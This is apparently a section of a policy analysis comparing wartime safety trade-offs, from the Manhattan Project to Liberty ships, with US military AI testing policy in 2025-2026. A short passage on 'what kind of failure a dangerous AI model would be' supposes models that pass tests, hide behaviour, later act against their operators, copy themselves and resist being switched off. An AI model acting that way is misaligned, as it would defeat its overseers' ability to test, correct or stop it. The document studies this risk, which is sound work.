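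Oppenheimer took a train across the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, Compton's enmity was below 1, even toward Nazi Germany.

The physicist Hans Bethe checked the idea while Oppenheimer was away. In a 1991 interview, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and had quickly persuaded the others. Teller later had Emil Konopinski, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, do a more thorough calculation.

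*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how the calculation worked. Very hot air would gain energy from fusion but lose energy because fast-moving electrons give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so the physicists calculated the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, at different temperatures. As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists estimated a high rate from the size of the nuclei.

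The calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere survives in a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may be more thorough than the wartime work. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's least reassuring result, which is that the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose and was only about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far larger. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

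The scientists were right, but they exploded the first bomb before anyone had those measurements. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, objects that secrecy prevented outside review and that the people checking whether the bomb was safe badly wanted it. They could have asked a second team to work on the problem independently, or told some colleagues to make the strongest case against going ahead. Ord's warning example is the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which American scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The test does show that experts can make large mistakes, but the comparison is a little unfair to the 1942 group. Castle Bravo's designers needed an accurate number, whereas Bethe only had to show that energy losses were much greater than gains.

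We don't know whether the work would have stopped if the answer had been less clear. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have halted the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe replied that there was never any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Buck's figure is therefore poor evidence of what risk the project's leaders would have tolerated.

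Compton could not have removed the danger by stopping American work either, because, as Ord notes, a secret German program could have caused the same disaster. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control.

### DuPont's spare fuel channels

DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium. The original design had 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, a DuPont chemist recalled that he and a colleague told their managers the reactor would probably fall short of its planned power. They proposed 2,004 channels, a third more, just as the shielding blocks were ready to ship. Some of the project's scientists complained that DuPont was being too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan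 Project*.

In late September 1944, the first reactor lost power and shut down within days of starting. Fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons a chain reaction needs. The physicist John Wheeler had worried about this and had calculated that fission products would cause serious trouble only if one of them absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any material then known. Xenon-135 absorbed them about 70 times as strongly. DuPont put fuel in the spare channels, which gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon, and workers removed the first finished fuel on Christmas Day. Babcock was certain that the reactor could not have made plutonium at the planned rate without the extra fuel.

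DuPont's engineers didn't foresee how strongly xenon would affect the reactor. They had left a margin in the design because they distrusted their own estimates, and it happened to cover the problem. The margin protected output rather than people, since a reactor shutting itself down would have hurt no one but could have delayed the bomb by months.

### Accident rates

Construction workers at Hanford and Oak Ridge were safer than most in the United States. The Manhattan District, the army organization that ran the atomic bomb project, reported in its official safety history (1947) that injury rates were 62 percent below those of comparable private industry. The history covers 548 million hours of work between January 1943 and June 1945.

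| Rates in 1944 | Lost-time injuries per million hours | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project construction | 6.50 | 0.14 |
| New military construction under the Army Corps of Engineers | 10.51 | 0.33 |
| Private construction | 27.70 | 0.44 |
| Manhattan Project plants and laboratories | 8.09 | 0.03 |
| Army Ordnance Department contractors | 6.50 | 0.06 |
| All US manufacturing | 18.40 | 0.08 |

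The Nuclear Museum counts 62 deaths at the two sites, 54 of them among construction employees. The Manhattan District estimated that 94 more people would have died if death rates had matched the average for American industry.

Haste created hazards. Men sometimes worked on four levels of a structure at once, with tools and steel above their heads, and DuPont put up one steel frame at night. The University of Chicago did some of its most important research in a former brewery and stable. The army responded by requiring every main contractor with at least 1,000 workers to employ a full-time safety engineer, and by appointing a board to investigate each fatal accident. Engineers gave the high-voltage tanks at one uranium plant five separate protections against electrocution.

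One reason for this care was that accidents slowed the work. Once a crew vacuuming dust from overhead beams had safety belts and lines, they worked so much faster that the contractor needed only half as many men. The army extended its safety campaign to the workers' homes, because someone hurt off duty was "just as much lost to the war effort". The whole safety program cost about $2.8 million, or 0.14 percent of the project's $2 billion.

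The safety staff wrote this history themselves, and they left out Los Alamos and ordinary suppliers. *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015) lists 24 fatal accidents there between 1943 and September 1946. Most victims were not scientists. An unreinforced trench collapsed on one laborer, and two others died when a dump truck carrying them to lunch overturned. Some deaths, such as a boy's drowning in a pond, had nothing to do with building a bomb.

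More importantly, the statistics cover only injuries that killed or disabled a worker or kept someone from work the next day. They would miss a cancer that appeared twenty years later. *AEC health and safety during first 32 years*, which reviews accidents under the Manhattan District and the civilian agency that succeeded it, attributes only six of 321 deaths to nuclear causes, but a record of accidents is a poor guide to illnesses that develop slowly.

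Still, the project tried to protect its own workers from slow illness. In July 1942 Compton created a health division, which set emission standards and studied radiation hazards, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Doctors remembered the young women who had painted watch dials with radium in the 1910s and 1920s and later developed bone cancer, so they limited how much plutonium a worker's body could hold, even though no one had yet become ill from it. Researchers later followed 26 of the most exposed Los Alamos workers for fifty years and found fewer deaths than expected, though the group was small.

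Planners also tried to protect nearby towns from a sudden disaster. They moved the full-scale plutonium plants to Hanford partly because Oak Ridge was too close to Knoxville, and they wanted nothing within four miles of the plants that extracted the plutonium. They made an exception for the first experimental reactor. In the fall of 1942 a committee agreed that a forest outside Chicago would be a safer site. When a labor dispute delayed construction there, Compton let Enrico Fermi build the reactor under the stands of a football stadium in the city. The reactor produced very little power and harmed nobody.

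### Patients, physicists and Hanford's waste

To enforce the limit on plutonium, doctors had to estimate how much was in a worker's body from the amount in their urine. They had data from animals but wanted data from people. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the project and its civilian successor injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. The first, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker who had come to the Oak Ridge hospital after a car crash.

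The plutonium injections offered the patients no medical benefit. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that, with one possible exception, the doctors had not told the patients they were part of an experiment. Medical custom already called for consent, but the existence of plutonium was secret. A newspaper reporter identified five of the patients in 1993, and most of the other names came out later.

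This case supports the hypothesis, since doctors made the program's workers safer by experimenting on people outside it who had no say. But only three of the 18 injections took place before Japan surrendered, so the war better explains why the doctors began the experiment than why they continued it.

Two physicists died in experiments at Los Alamos soon after the fighting ended. Scientists there placed neutron-reflecting materials around a plutonium core by hand to test how close it was to a chain reaction. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a brick onto the core. He died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was holding two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver when it slipped, and he died after nine days. Wellerstein writes that such experiments then effectively stopped until the laboratory could devise new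 safety rules. The laboratory later had scientists do them by remote control.

This case fits the hypothesis less well. Both failures were immediate and killed skilled members of the program, yet the laboratory ended hands-on work only after the second death. There was also no longer a deadline to beat Germany or Japan, so the more likely explanation is that people kept working as they had during the war.

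The most serious harm at Hanford came slowly, from leaking waste tanks. Engineers stored liquid radioactive waste in underground tanks with a single steel wall as a temporary measure, but the government kept building such tanks into the 1960s. Operators first suspected a leak in 1956. About a third of Hanford's 177 waste tanks are thought to have leaked, and the cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

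Hanford also released radioactive iodine into the air, most of it in 1945. Operators wanted plutonium quickly, so they processed used fuel before most of the iodine had decayed. Hanford waited longer after the war, which reduced the releases. People living downwind did not learn the scale of the releases until 1986. A large federal study later found no clear connection between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but nobody had measured the doses at the time.

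Most of the waste in the tanks comes from the Cold War, when Hanford made far more plutonium than it had during World War II. Hanford chose a temporary storage method because of the war, and decades of rivalry without a great-power war kept it in use.

### Vaccines, ships and pilots

The US Army caused one of the largest known outbreaks of hepatitis when it vaccinated its soldiers against yellow fever. In 1941 it began vaccinating troops bound for the tropics, and it soon extended vaccination to most of its soldiers, partly because officials feared Japan might use yellow fever as a weapon. The Rockefeller Foundation made the vaccine and stabilized it with human blood serum. Some of the serum carried hepatitis B, a virus that nobody had yet identified.

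The foundation had received warnings. In 1937, British doctors had described jaundice after yellow fever vaccination, and the foundation's own scientists in Brazil had seen similar outbreaks and stopped using human serum in the vaccine. But hepatitis B usually takes two to five months to cause symptoms, so the vaccine seemed safe while the Army was giving it to hundreds of thousands of men.

Soldiers began falling ill in large numbers in March 1942. About 50,000 went to hospital that year and dozens died. Researchers who tested veterans' blood in the 1980s estimated that about 330,000 had been infected. The Army had missed the vaccine's delayed harm, but it acted within weeks once many soldiers became ill. It stopped using the vaccine in April and replaced it with one made without human serum.

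Shipyards also took a risk to save time. The United States built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, and welded their steel hull plates together because riveting was slower. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can run all the way around the ship. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker with a welded hull, broke almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon.

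The government set up a board of investigation that spring. It studied about 4,700 welded merchant ships of all types and found fractures in about 970 of them. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died. Investigators found that the steel became brittle in the cold and that stress built up at the square corners of the cargo hatches. Shipyards rounded and reinforced the corners and riveted strips onto hulls to stop cracks from spreading. Serious fractures became much less common. The yards kept building welded ships instead of returning to riveted ones because welding had become safe enough.

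It was reasonable to keep building the ships during the investigation. German submarines sank more than 1,000 Allied merchant ships in 1942 alone, so a slower, safer building program would probably have led to more deaths than it prevented.

The US Army Air Forces accepted a much higher death toll. To get more pilots, they stopped requiring two years of college and cut the basic training course to about half its prewar length. Between December 1941 and August 1945, nearly 15,000 people died in Army aircraft accidents within the United States. Many were trainees, but the total also includes experienced crews moving planes or people. The Air Forces set up a safety office in 1943 and lengthened the course slightly in 1944, and the accident rate per flying hour fell as the war went on.

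Training crashes killed the program's own members immediately and in plain view, and could also destroy aircraft. Under the hypothesis, commanders should have worked hard to prevent these deaths. They made flying safer but never slowed training enough to bring deaths close to zero. The losses did not threaten the program, which trained more than 190,000 pilots.

### Unapproved drugs in the Gulf War

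In December 1990, weeks before the US-led attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, the Food and Drug Administration changed a rule so that the military could give troops certain unapproved drugs without their informed consent. The Pentagon argued that soldiers who refused protection against chemical or biological weapons would endanger their whole unit.

The waiver covered pyridostigmine bromide, a pill the FDA had approved for a muscle disease but not as protection against nerve gas. About 250,000 American troops took it. The waiver also covered a vaccine against botulinum toxin, though commanders eventually made it voluntary. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1991.

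Many veterans later developed lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems. Expert panels have disagreed about whether the pills were partly responsible. The military's poor records of who had taken them make the question harder to answer. Iraq did not use nerve gas against the troops in battle, so the war did not show how much the pills would have helped.

In 1998, seven years after the Gulf War, Congress restored troops' protection in a stricter form. Only the president, rather than the FDA and the Pentagon, can now waive troops' consent to an unapproved drug, and must do so in writing. The FDA withdrew its 1990 rule the next year. The president can still suspend the protection in a future war, and a separate power added after 2001 lets the president take away troops' right to refuse products that the FDA has authorized for emergencies.

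### Which dangers the programs guarded against

The table covers the cases in which someone relaxed a standard or used a riskier method.

| Case | What changed, and why | Who bore the harm | When it showed | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | No informed consent, to learn how the body excretes plutonium | Hospital patients | Five names became public in 1993, most others later | New consent rules in 1947, but one more injection followed |
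| Daghlian and Slotin | Risky tests by hand, from habit and haste | Two physicists | At once | Remote control after the second death |
| Hanford's waste | Temporary tanks and early processing, to get plutonium sooner | Nearby residents and later taxpayers | After years or decades | Better controls came slowly, and cleanup continues |
| Yellow fever vaccine | Mass use despite warnings, to protect troops quickly | Soldiers | After two to five months | Safer vaccine within months |
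| Liberty ships | Welding in place of rivets, to build faster | Crews | Within about a year | Yards kept welding but changed the design |
| Pilot training | Shorter courses and lower entry standards, to get more pilots | Trainees and other crew | At once | Slightly longer course in 1944 |
| Gulf War drugs | No informed consent, for fear of chemical and biological attack | Possibly veterans | After months or years | Stricter law in 1998 |

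Hanford's waste and the plutonium injections fit the hypothesis best. The Manhattan Project built its Hanford reactor with spare fuel channels, which guarded against a plutonium shortage that would have delayed the bomb. But it stored waste in temporary tanks, where a leak would not have delayed the bomb, and injected plutonium into patients without their knowledge.

Pilot training shows that a program can also tolerate immediate harm to its own members if the losses are small enough for it to continue. The rules on plutonium in workers' bodies count against the other half of the hypothesis, because doctors were guarding against cancers that might have taken decades to appear. The doctors knew what had happened to the radium painters, and workers might have quit if they had stopped believing they were safe. Hanford's remote site was also meant to protect outsiders, although an accident that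 killed people in a nearby town would also have exposed the project and perhaps ended it.

A simpler explanation is that wartime programs take precautions that cause little delay. A few physicists did the calculations about the atmosphere while others kept working on the bomb. DuPont decided that the delay from adding fuel channels was acceptable, and accident prevention made construction faster. Processing fuel later at Hanford would have delayed the supply of plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told scientists that even wrong decisions were better than none and that time was worth more than money. No wartime program in these cases accepted a long delay to prevent a disaster. The two explanations often predict the same behavior, and these cases can't settle which is better.

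The cases are also very few and far from a random sample. All are American, and most come from one war that the United States won without fighting on its mainland. They became famous because of their outcomes, so quiet successes and hidden failures are missing. A government close to defeat might take far greater risks.

Peacetime programs did some of the same things. From 1949, the Soviet Union dumped radioactive waste from its first plutonium plant into a river that villagers used for drinking water. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Alabama to study the disease. Secrecy and weak oversight, rather than war itself, may therefore explain much of the neglect in the wartime cases.

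### What kind of failure a dangerous AI model would be

Wartime developers would probably fix some dangerous flaws in AI models faster than others. They would quickly fix a model that often hit friendly vehicles, much as shipyards fixed the cracking hulls, but they would have less reason to fix one that mainly harmed foreign civilians or people at home whom it wrongly marked as suspects.

If an AI model behaved well during testing but later acted against its operators, armed forces might already have deployed it widely, as they had the yellow fever vaccine before the first symptoms appeared. Unlike the vaccine, the model might then be impossible to withdraw if it had copied itself or controlled systems that commanders could not switch off.

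In the worst case, such a model could destroy the program along with everyone else, as igniting the atmosphere would have done. Both explanations suggest that leaders would then take the danger seriously, but only if they believed in it and could check it quickly. Teller's colleagues could check it on paper because they had a good theory of how hot gas loses energy. Even with pessimistic assumptions, they could show that the reaction would die out. AI researchers have no theory that gives a comparable safety factor for a new model, so they must rely on tests, which take time and can miss rare or deliberately hidden behavior. Experts also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

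Leaders of an AI program could therefore neglect loss of control, even though it could end the program, because it would appear late and take a long time to rule out. A visible accident might change their minds, as the *Schenectady* did for shipbuilders. But the *Schenectady* was one ship at a dock, so engineers could examine the broken hull and redesign the others. An AI accident would be as useful only if it were small enough to survive and developers could find its cause.

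## What military urgency has done to AI testing since 2025

Armed forces in a hurry are tempted to shorten tests. Since 2025 the US government has dropped some checks on the AI it uses and added others. These changes are part of the closest we have to direct evidence on the third premise, that war weakens safety norms. The evidence also includes two limited wars. In 2026 the United States used a frontier model to help choose targets in Iran, and since 2023 Ukraine has had drones that can find targets by themselves.

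Neither war was between great powers. Most of the evidence is also about how armed forces use AI, with much less about how companies develop it.

### Testing as a "blocker"

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on January 9, some weeks before the war with Iran. In it, Defense Secretary Hegseth called military AI a race and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. He said in a speech that month that the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

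Several of the strategy's instructions affect testing:

- A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- The newest AI models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and officials must make this a main criterion when they buy models.
- Officials must track how fast the priority projects deploy AI. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions.

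None of these measures counts errors directly, though a system that failed often should score badly on its missions.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would take "alignment" to refer to the goals AI systems pursue, but in government it can also mean agreement between offices, and the strategy doesn't define the word. Either way, Hegseth didn't estimate the two risks or say when caution should take priority over speed.

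The board cannot waive laws. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, and federal law requires realistic tests before a major weapon goes into full production. But the Pentagon buys most AI as software or as a service, so the board can probably waive most of the rules on testing it.

Hegseth had already cut the testing office in May 2025, ordering it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ending its contractor support. His reasons were duplicated work and savings of more than $300 million a year, rather than war. The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut does not mean half as many tests, but it does leave fewer people who can tell a service that its test was too easy.

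Even fewer staff oversee the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026, the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts authorized for this work. By April, 29 of the 64 steps in its plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritized other tasks, such as writing guidance on generative AI.

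That lapse began before Hegseth took office, so ordinary understaffing explains part of the neglect. The January strategy then gave the same few people many more systems to watch.

### What 30 days of testing can show

When a model reaches the armed forces a month after its public release, its developer has already tested it, but mostly for public uses. The Pentagon would have to test it for military uses itself, and the time available limits what it can learn.

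To be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* tests with no failures. The exact number, *n*, is given by (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Tests per day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 1,000 |

A computer can easily put a thousand questions to a model in a day, but exercises with real operators, maps and sensor data are much slower. At ten a day, a month of exercises could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but not a lower one. Even that holds only if the tests resemble actual use and the model behaves the same way in both.

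Testers also have more models to evaluate. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most secret networks to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). If each supplier released a model every three months, testers would receive a new one about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

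They think the Pentagon was right to clear away many old rules, and that the slow procedures it used for narrow, unchanging AI systems don't suit models that do many tasks and keep changing. But they argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because if nobody has figured out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

The order to move faster has not always sped up the work. The strategy gave seven priority projects six months to show their first results, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed that deadline and has not explained where the projects stand.

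### Two readings of the June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, after the campaign against Iran. He told the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security users of AI to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the best frontier models available without delay. He also told them to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

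Trump gave officials until September 3 to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and to write a policy for governing AI across national security systems. He gave them until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI and a strategy for managing its risks. He also asked for an AI test range, provided Congress pays for it.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order signed three days earlier as a turn toward caution after a year and a half of deregulation. Klare's evidence includes the demand for rigorous testing, a ban on unlawful surveillance, and the power to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Klare attributes the change to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, and reports of AI models bypassing their safeguards.

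Kane and Chaudhry think the memorandum continued the policy of adopting AI first and developing ways to check it later. They object that Trump put no office in charge of assurance, the work of making sure that systems are safe and do what they should, and directed no money to it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift from careful governance to fast adoption.

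Both sides overstate their case a little. Pentagon policy already required rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, and unlawful surveillance was by definition already illegal, so these parts of the memorandum are less new than Klare suggests. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires deployment of new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text. Trump also made the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA responsible for test methods, but he did not name anyone to carry out the tests. Kane and Chaudhry are more persuasive on that practical point, because a standard method is little use without people to apply it.

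The memorandum also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. That guidance listed forbidden uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum has no comparable list, although a classified annex or later policy could contain one.

One of the new assurance requirements could work against safety. Companies must not be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier switching off a model during an operation, but a developer who discovered a dangerous flaw could not shut down or correct the model without first persuading officials. That might take a day in peacetime but could take longer during a war, when officials would have to decide whether to give up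 a system that appeared to be working.

### The autonomous weapons policy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has the most detailed testing rules of these documents. Autonomous weapons must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get instructions from its operator. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised defenses that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship.

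A revision was due in September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

The policy has always allowed for emergencies. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the current version came out. A war with China would clearly qualify. Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA), the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver, identify the weapon, and explain the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. The law does not prevent waivers, and the weapon could already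 be in use by the time Congress hears of one.

The directive does not cover the ways the armed forces are known to use frontier AI. It excludes autonomous cyber operations and systems that aren't weapons. A language model that recommends targets to an officer does not count as a weapon, even if the officer approves every recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The strictest policy therefore covers a use of frontier AI that may not yet exist, while software that helps choose targets falls under general rules that the Barrier Removal Board can waive more easily.

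### Choosing targets in Iran

The US campaign against Iran shows how far this second kind of use had gone by early 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry, drawing on press reports and Pentagon data, write that the system helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to a book on the program, the system's capacity later reached 5,000 targets in a day.

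The number of targets per day doesn't show whether the checking was careful or hasty, because many people can check at once. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but if each needed ten minutes of an analyst's attention, seven analysts working at any one time could get through them all, and 35 could get through 5,000. A large headquarters could find that many. To judge how careful the checking was, we would need to know how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

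The Pentagon does not appear to have published either figure or how it tested Claude for this job. It has given no error rate. If 1 percent of the strikes hit the wrong target, that would be 130 strikes.

Kane and Chaudhry fear that analysts will defer to a model that writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates. People tend to trust automated advice too much, and a tired analyst near the end of a shift is likely to do so. They also cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark has limited relevance to targeting because it dates from April 2025, so the models it tested were old by the time of the war, and because it measures what a model recalls from training. A targeting system can look up intelligence reports, and the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on whether those reports are right.

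Errors in the reports would be hard to blame on AI, because similar errors happen without it. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps. Testing a model more thoroughly would not correct such maps. Faster targeting could still make these mistakes more common, because people would have less time to notice that a building had changed hands.

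Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports a letter from Democratic lawmakers who were concerned that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of governance, and that faulty operations may have resulted. The letter requests an investigation but does not establish that errors occurred. Iran is evidence that armed forces will depend on a frontier model in combat, but investigators would need to compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't before concluding that hasty testing caused deaths.

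### A drone approved in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine has been fighting for its survival, so its choices may be a better guide to how a desperate government would act than those of the United States in Iran. One example is the Saker Scout, a small Ukrainian drone that can recognize 64 types of military object. The defense ministry approved it for use in September 2023. The next month, its maker told New Scientist that the drones had already attacked without an operator, though only on a small scale.

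Ukraine has strong reasons to accept this. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred meters. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A country short of soldiers and shells would suffer badly if it waited a year for such a gain.

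Under martial law, Ukraine's defense ministry can approve a weapon after shortened trials instead of the full peacetime program. These trials mainly establish that the weapon works. Further testing happens at the front, where soldiers report what fails and developers change the software, sometimes within days. In 2025 the government began inviting foreign companies to test their weapons at the front.

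Combat testing quickly reveals whether a drone crashes or loses its target, but it is much worse at revealing whether a drone attacks the wrong people. When a drone without a radio link strikes a farm truck behind Russian lines, Ukrainian soldiers may never find out. It is not publicly known how often the Saker Scout has made such mistakes.

Ukraine's methods would also work poorly for frontier AI. The Saker Scout runs a small image-recognition program, and one faulty drone can do only limited damage before its battery runs out. Engineers can accept failures of that size and learn from them. A frontier model running on military networks could make the same mistake in thousands of places.

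### Checks before a model's release

While the Pentagon was trying to deploy models sooner, the White House created a way for officials to examine some of them earlier. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June 2 executive order that rejected licensing, directed agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. If a model crosses a threshold, the director of the NSA can label it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as banks and power grid operators that want to find their own weaknesses first.

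Klare describes this as independent review before public release. The 30 days end when partners get the model, which is before public release, so the government may have longer before the public gets it. But the threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but tended to deceive its operators would not be covered.

Rivalry with China weakened the executive order before Trump signed it. In May he canceled a signing ceremony because he disliked the text. He said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, and Trump signed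 a version with 30.

This is one of the few cases in which we can see the fear of falling behind directly affect a safety measure, and the measure concerns the release of new models, not only their use. The fear led to a two-thirds cut in the measure's maximum length, but the measure survived.

The government has also shown that it can act without a licensing law, as when it restricted Anthropic models for 18 days in June. In the September accord, six companies agreed to outside audits. Auditors might notice if a company dropped its tests under military pressure, because they would be outside both the company and the armed forces. But they would need government clearance to check military versions of a model.

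Some members of Congress want to go further. A Senate committee approved rules on military AI in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

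### Why some rules loosened while others tightened

One possible explanation is that governments tighten rules on AI that others could use against them and loosen rules on AI they use themselves. The table compares the main changes with this explanation.

| Change | Effect on checks | Main danger concerned | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to the testing office, 2025 | Looser | US weapons that fail or hit the wrong target | Yes |
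| Notice of waivers for autonomous weapons | Tighter | US weapons that fail or hit the wrong target | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Looser | Errors by models the armed forces use | Yes |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | Tighter, but voluntary | Hackers who use a model against US networks | Yes |
| Limits on suppliers' control, June 2026 | Tighter | A company that disables or changes a model | Yes |
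| Standard test methods, June 2026 | Tighter on paper | Errors by models the government uses | No |

The two exceptions are weak, because Congress asked only to be notified of waivers and the test methods came without testers to apply them. So the idea fits the measures with the largest practical effect. It also fits the government's treatment of Mythos, since officials worried about who else might get the model while the NSA was using it on Chinese networks.

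Another explanation is that officials respond mainly to dangers they can see. The hacking danger was easy to see once Mythos had found real flaws in software, whereas nobody has publicly proved that AI caused a wrongful strike in Iran. If that is right, a well-documented targeting disaster would lead officials to tighten the rules on their own systems as well, much as shipbuilders changed their designs after the *Schenectady* broke. No such disaster has come to light, so we can't tell from the government's record since 2025 which explanation is better.

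The timing also fits poorly with the claim that war itself weakens safety norms. The Pentagon cut its testing office and adopted its "wartime approach" before the war with Iran, and the tighter rules in June came after the campaign. Rivalry with China and a general dislike of bureaucracy were enough to loosen the rules. The June rules mostly addressed other concerns, so they don't show that the war made anyone more careful. If officials in peacetime already weigh risks as they would in a war, there is less room for an actual war to loosen the rules further.

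In a war with China, the deputy secretary could still waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, Congress could suspend the testing laws, and developers could stop submitting their models to a voluntary review that delayed them by a month. The government might instead make that review compulsory if it feared that China would steal or copy a model that was good at hacking.

A frontier model that might act against its own operators doesn't fit fully into either category. The government would be using it and would want it quickly, but the model could also turn on the government without an enemy's help. Klare lists the misbehavior of advanced models among the reasons for the June directives, which suggests that some officials already see it as a threat. If Hegseth meant this kind of misbehavior by imperfect alignment in the January strategy, he treated it as a drawback of moving fast.

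## Secrecy in wartime research and its effect on safety

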